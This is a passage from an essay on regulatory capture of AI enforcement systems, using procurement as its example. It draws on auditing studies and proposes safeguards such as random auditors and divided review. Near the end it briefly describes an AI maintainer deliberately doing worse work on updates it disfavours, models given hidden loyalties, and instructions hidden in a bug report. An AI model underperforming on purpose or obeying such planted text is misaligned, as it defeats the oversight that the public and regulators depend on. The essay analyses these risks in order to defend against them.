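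Lindsey and AISI worry mainly about models that misbehave on their own, not about engineers whom a builder has won over. But an auditor checking whether engineers had made an enforcer favour a builder would use many of the same tools. For now, she would be unwise to rely on the reasons the enforcer gives for approving a bid, or on a reading of its internal activity. She would learn more from its decisions, its training data and the record of who changed what.

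### When each argument wins

The argument that capture gets harder applies well to a benefits agency that decides millions of small, similar claims. No single claim is worth much to an organised interest, so a bias has to affect many claims to be worth securing, and an auditor with a few hundred matched pairs would probably find it. The files are also similar enough that she can change one detail and keep everything else the same.

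The argument that technical opacity makes capture easier is stronger where a few decisions are worth a great deal of money, as in awarding motorway contracts or supervising large banks. One favourable decision may repay the cost of winning over the engineers. Auditors also have fewer past cases to rerun, and they find it harder to change one detail of a large bank's accounts without making the rest implausible.

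Who has access to the enforcer can reverse either result. If a vendor lets only its own staff run it, a crude bias in a benefits system could last for years, as Colorado's wrong rules did. Even a procurement system may be harder to capture than the inspectors it replaced if an independent auditor can run every version and inspect the training data. The auditor has to keep that access after each update, because a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

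The value of automated enforcement also depends on how well the people it replaces did the job. China's automatic monitors replaced officials who had a strong reason to cheat and cheated on a large scale, so even a system that people sometimes tampered with was an improvement. If automation replaced honest, well-paid inspectors who check one another's work, the public would benefit less and an interest group would have more to gain from capturing the system.

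In an enforcer meant to last for generations, a rare bias can alter more decisions, but auditors also have more time to find it. At 10,000 cases a year, a bias of one in 10,000 would alter about a hundred decisions in a century. An auditor who tested 500 fresh pairs every year, with the randomness switched off, would have a 39% chance of finding it within ten years and a 99% chance within a hundred. If the regime certified the system as loyal after the first year's tests and then stopped testing, the chance would stay at about 5%.

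## Ways to prevent capture and how well they work

Human agencies seem to resist capture better than Stigler's theory predicts, so some of their defences may be worth copying. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture varies a good deal between agencies. They suspect that most agencies are captured to some degree, but they found little credible evidence of extreme capture. The best-tested defence that an institution could adapt for an AI enforcer's maintainers is an auditor whom the audited party neither chooses nor pays.

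Two well-known examples of capture looked weaker after researchers checked the records. In one, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies that American stations could use. Later writers commonly blamed the established stations, which would have faced more competitors on a wider band. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had put improper pressure on the commission. The stations had little need to, because every major group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the refusal as a way to keep costs down and broadcasts clear.

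Carrigan argues that the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling agency whose staff accepted gifts from oil companies, was mainly following its political mandate, although it looks more like a captured agency. At a seminar described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he argued that most of the misconduct happened in the unit that collected oil and gas revenue. That unit worked from Colorado, while the regulators worked mainly near the Gulf. Congress's priorities also fit his argument, since for years it had paid close attention to revenue and little to safety, and had funded revenue collection more generously.

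His evidence doesn't clear the regulators completely. Carpenter and Moss cite a New York Times report from May 2010 that investigators had found fraternising and drugs at the agency's Louisiana office. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would also reverse the burden of proof by presuming capture when an agency consistently adopts the safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose. His rule would catch cases that Carpenter and Moss's definition misses, but it would also treat agencies that agreed with industry for good reasons as captured.

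### When to repair an enforcer and when to scrap it

How bad capture is affects what to do about it. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves it worth having. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a fresh start. Moss and Carpenter express the difference in a formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the loss due to capture. The cutoff η (the Greek letter eta) is the net benefit that the regulation must reach to be preferable to the alternative. Capture is strong when:

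*B* − *K* − *C* < η

Suppose the procurement authority's AI enforcer saves the public €100 million a year and costs €20 million to run, for a net benefit of €80 million. If the authority scrapped it and rehired inspectors, they would bring a net benefit of €50 million, so η is 50. Capture is strong if it costs the public more than €30 million a year. If contractors have obtained exemptions that cost €12 million, the enforcer still brings a net benefit of €68 million, and the authority should keep and repair it. If the exemptions cost €45 million, the net benefit is only €35 million and the inspectors would do better.

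Whether capture counts as weak depends heavily on what the authority would use instead of the enforcer. If it had no inspectors to go back to, η would be zero, and the same €45 million loss would count as weak capture. Even an enforcer that served the contractors in everything it did would be only weakly captured if it happened to stop enough fraud.

The authority should also consider what a repair would achieve. If spending another €5 million a year on auditors cut the loss from €45 million to €15 million, the net benefit would be €60 million, more than rehiring the inspectors would bring. Scrapping the AI enforcer makes sense when no affordable repair would beat rehiring, or when the authority no longer trusts the people who would make the repair.

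Governments sometimes abolish a failed regulator and start again. The US Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator. Replacing an AI enforcer requires some care, because a new system that learns from the old system's decisions may learn to favour the same companies.

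### Dividing the work

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses a mathematical model to show that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. Each regulator then knows less and can do less for the firm, and the firm has to make more deals.

Suppose three reviewers, each working for a different body, check every update to the procurement system. All of them see the full test results, and any one of them can stop the update by reporting a fault. A contractor that wants to keep a fault hidden must bribe all three. If each reviewer would want €2 million to give up the reward for an honest report, the total bribe rises from €2 million to €6 million. If each has a 30% chance of reporting the attempted bribe, the contractor's risk of being reported rises from 30% to 66%. Much of this protection disappears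 if a majority can approve the update, because the contractor then needs to bribe only two reviewers.

Moss and Carpenter spell out an objection that McCarty's work on complex industries suggests. If regulators struggle mainly because they lack expertise, dividing them spreads the experts more thinly and can make each group more dependent on the industry. If one strong team would find 80% of subtle faults and three weaker reviewers would each find only 20%, the three together would find about 49%. Dividing the team would then make bribery more expensive, but the authority would miss more of the faults that nobody had paid to hide.

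The Minerals Management Service's revenue and regulatory units were already separate, and they had trouble passing production data to each other. Carrigan found that US agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, but he doubted that splitting the agency further would do much to prevent another spill.

An authority could avoid some of this drawback by dividing the permissions and sharing the knowledge. The reviewers could use the same tools and train together but answer to different employers. At a minimum, nobody should be able to approve their own changes. The software has to enforce this, since the xAI employee who altered Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed the company's review.

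### Public comment and the press

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. The legal scholar Steven Croley argued from case studies that this openness helps reporters, public-interest lawyers and watchdog groups most, because industry would find ways to follow the agency's work without it. Susan Webb Yackee, who studied rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation, found that comments from state and local officials could be a useful counterweight to business. In a model by Laffont and Tirole, public hearings let watchdog groups change a rule proposed by a regulator who may side with the industry, but the benefit depends on how effective the groups are.

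The procurement authority could publish each proposed update with a plain description and a list of last year's bids that the new version would have decided differently. Residents can't read a model's weights, but they would notice if the list showed forty more approvals for the same three firms.

Contractors could respond by overwhelming the authority with comments, as Wagner described. The authority could also ignore the comments, as the US banking regulator largely did in 2003. Engineers may also release small updates every week, and few residents will study fifty a year. If the authority asked for comments only on updates that changed more than 1% of decisions, an update could change up to 100 of the system's 10,000 yearly decisions without the authority asking for comments, which leaves ample room to favour one firm.

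Newspapers can reach people who never read official notices. Moss and Mary Oey examined three cases in which weakly organised groups won against strong ones in Congress, and in each case horror stories in the press came before the main legislative progress. For example, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's fierce objections, after reports of the pollution at Love Canal. But such stories depend on someone having been harmed, and when an AI enforcer wrongly approves a builder, that may not happen until a school roof collapses.

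### A seat for residents

In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the firm, which they called tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. At the procurement authority, a residents' group would receive the test results and the record of changes, and would attend the engineers' meetings with the vendor. Ayres and Braithwaite realised that a firm might capture the group as well, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

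American insurance regulation shows how weak a seat for consumer representatives can be. State insurance commissioners coordinate through a national association that pays for these representatives to attend its meetings. The 2009 budget for this was $120,000, which the consumer advocate Birnbaum said was less than one industry lobbyist earned, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009). Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor and one of the representatives, said that most of them had other jobs and little time to press their case between meetings. The industry sent more than a thousand people, many of them former regulators, Birnbaum said in PropertyCasualty360's *a seat at the table* (2010). Both men were arguing for stronger consumer representation, but the imbalance they described is large.

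Schwarcz later studied state programmes of this kind and suggested that they work best when the representatives share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy. A related idea is the "proxy advocate", a government office or lawyer who represents the public before an agency. Stein, in *Perilous Proxies*, notes that the federal advocates of the 1970s were short-lived but that states still use them, mostly for utility customers, who share an interest in lower bills.

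Residents who want schools to be both cheap and safe may be harder to represent. They would also need their own engineer, because a volunteer can't do much with a test report on a language model. At €150,000 a year, the engineer would cost each of the country's 2.8 million residents about five cents. By Olson's logic, they won't organise to collect the money, so the state would have to pay.

### Dissent and careers inside the team

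Kwak suggested that agencies appoint independent "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view, partly as a defence against cultural capture. At the procurement authority, one engineer could write the strongest case against each update, and the manager would have to answer it before release. This would cost little, but Moss and Carpenter list the idea without citing any trial. Colleagues may soon stop listening to someone whose job is to object. It might help to rotate the role or to let the devil's advocate run her own tests, since a failed test is harder to dismiss than an opinion.

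An authority can also make it safer for engineers to report faults they find. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes a scheme that the US Federal Aviation Administration has run since 1975. Airlines and their staff can report safety problems, and the agency generally promises not to punish them unless the problem involved a crime or an inspection was already coming. One scholar put the total at about 900,000 reports. Reiss can't show that the scheme caused the fall in fatal accidents, but it gave the agency information it could not have obtained otherwise.

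A similar promise would let a maintainer admit that her last update had weakened the system. Unlike a large cash reward, it would give her no reason to create faults to report. But relations can get too friendly. One of the aviation agency's senior inspectors was so close to Southwest Airlines' managers that the agency's staff let the airline fly planes with known problems and warned it of inspections in advance.

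An engineer who hopes to work for the vendor also has a reason to please it. McCarty recommended that agencies in complex fields develop training and career paths that depend less on the industry. Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise and were more independent of the industries they regulated. Other differences, such as the politics of guns, could also explain this. Shapiro thinks scholars of capture have neglected the value of a strong civil service.

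A government could create a corps of engineers who maintain enforcers for many agencies, so that an engineer's next promotion comes from the corps rather than a contractor. The corps would have to pay well enough to compete with AI companies. It would also have to recruit widely, or its engineers might develop a shared outlook.

### Courts and legislatures

Courts can overturn a captured decision. Elizabeth Magill, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, values judicial review because weak parties can use it as well as strong ones, and because it is often good at exposing decisions that lack logic or evidence. US federal judges, who serve for life, are also harder to influence than most regulators. But a court can review a decision only after someone with a legal right to sue does so.

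A rival bidder could sue over a contract that the enforcer wrongly approved, but residents often couldn't. Even a successful case might correct only one contract. To do more, the court would have to order the authority to fix the fault and recheck every affected bid, and the authority could do the rechecking only if it had kept the old version and its records. Judges may also defer to the authority on technical questions, as the Supreme Court did to the banking regulator over credit card fees.

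Legislators could act earlier by approving a system before anyone uses it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban the executive branch from using most AI in certain high-risk areas, which might include criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. The president could then ask Congress to pass a law permitting a particular system. The request would set out the system's test results, its safeguards, who may use it and which later changes are allowed. The proposal is based on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, since the design of an AI system that does the work of a whole department may matter as much as the choice of the department's head.

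The list of permitted changes would constrain maintainers most. Congress might allow security fixes and changes that preserve the system's main functions, and prohibit its use for new and riskier purposes. Someone would have to decide which category each update belongs to, and a contractor's favour could easily be presented as a routine change to reduce false alarms, which would seem to preserve the main function.

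The proposal would also require a lot from Congress, which is gridlocked and has few technical experts. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges this problem and suggests a new congressional office for AI, with separate staff for the majority and the minority so each party has advisers it trusts. No country has tried the full scheme. It would probably exempt most ordinary agencies, perhaps including procurement, and it would not help if a special interest had captured the legislature.

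### Auditors who don't depend on the audited

The strongest evidence for any of these remedies comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

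In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 473 plants to either the new system or the old one. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

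In the other group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid all the auditors a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so at least part of the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding better auditors.

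Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped. False reporting continued on a smaller scale. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while rechecks found 14% there.

Italy has tried random assignment on a national scale. Until 2011, mayors chose the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets. The government then switched to a lottery, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more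 property tax from buildings they had not been taxing properly. The effect came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

These were the national government's goals, so the results show that towns followed its wishes more closely but don't establish that residents were better off. The lottery also brought in many new auditors and ended reappointments, either of which could explain part of the change.

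The procurement authority could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each new version of its system, and pay them all from a central fund. It would also need to bar the auditors from other work for the vendor or the bidders, to avoid the conflict of interest that arose in China, where cities could still hire the firms that ran their air monitors. A second auditor could repeat a sample of the audits, as in Gujarat.

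Paying auditors for accuracy is harder here than in pollution control, because a second engineer can measure the true level of pollution, while two honest auditors may disagree about whether a bid was suspicious. The authority could instead plant a known bias in a copy of the system and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract of this kind, which is easier to arrange with software than with a factory chimney. The harder problem in a small country may be finding enough qualified auditors to make a random draw worthwhile.

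### Letting AI do the maintenance

An authority might prefer to replace all the engineers with AI. AI companies already use AI for much of their own technical work, and Claude, for example, now writes much of Anthropic's code. An AI doesn't need a job with a contractor and has no former classmates at the vendor. The authority could also record everything the AI did and have it repeat the same task.

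But people would still write an AI maintainer's instructions and approve its work. If AI reduced the team from twelve engineers to two, a contractor would have only two people to win over, and each would control more. The Institute for Law & AI warns that human staff restrain a government partly because they fear prosecution, care about their reputations and have consciences. An obedient AI maintainer would carry out a corrupt order that one of the twelve engineers might have refused. A contractor might also bypass the staff by hiding instructions in a bug report that the AI reads.

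An AI maintainer may also have its own biases. Lamerton and Roger deliberately gave models a hidden loyalty to one politician, and ordinary training might produce a subtler preference that nobody intended.

Suppose an AI maintainer came to treat penalties for missing paperwork as unfair to small builders. It might do slightly worse work on every update meant to catch missing paperwork, and the enforcer would gradually depart from its founding rules. This would be capture only if a special interest had caused the bias, for instance by influencing how the vendor trained the model. The authority could test for such a bias by giving the AI equally difficult tasks, some that tighten enforcement and some that loosen it, and comparing how well it does them.

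Three copies of one model would probably share the same biases, so using them all as reviewers would add little protection. Models from different companies might do better. For now, adding an AI reviewer seems safer than replacing the human reviewers, because a contractor would have to get past both.

### Who checks the auditors

Anyone who can check the maintainers also becomes a target for capture. In Gujarat, the High Court introduced private auditors in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. The auditors then falsified pollution readings, and researchers had to hire engineers to check them. Carpenter and Moss describe capture and its remedies as developing together, like an old game of cat and mouse.

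A few layers of oversight can be enough if the overseers fail independently of one another. If each layer misses a fifth of the faults that reach it, one layer lets through 20%, two let through 4% and three let through less than 1%. Extra layers help less when all the overseers share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all hope to work for the same vendor and so ignore its faults. One layer then lets through 28% of faults on average, two let through about 14% and three about 11%, and adding more layers can't bring the figure below 10%. At that point the authority would gain more from an overseer with a different employer and training than from another of the same kind.

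Assigning auditors at random limits the problem by making it less worthwhile to win them over. If a contractor has won over ten of the forty auditors on the list, it has a 25% chance of drawing a friendly one in any year. But a hidden favour has to get past every audit, and the chance of drawing a friendly auditor four years in a row is about 0.4%.

Some overseers are harder to capture because they deal with many industries. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz make this argument about the White House office that reviews regulations from across the US government. Builders would have to compete with banks, farmers and drug companies for its attention. A national audit office that examined enforcers in tax, benefits and procurement might have the same advantage, though its staff would know less about building.

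Overseers can also check one another in a circle instead of a chain. A residents' group could publish its disagreements with the auditor, a losing bidder could take both to court, and the auditor could examine complaints from each. Physical evidence helps most because it depends less on anyone's honesty. If an engineer drills into the walls of a random sample of finished schools, a contractor can't change the strength of the concrete by befriending her. The contractor could still try to influence her report, but a second engineer could drill again to check it.

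None of these measures protects the rules that govern the overseers. In December 2019, eight years after Italy adopted its lottery, large municipalities persuaded the national government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again. The procurement authority's lottery would be safer in a statute than in the authority's own regulations, because contractors would have to win a public vote in parliament to remove it.
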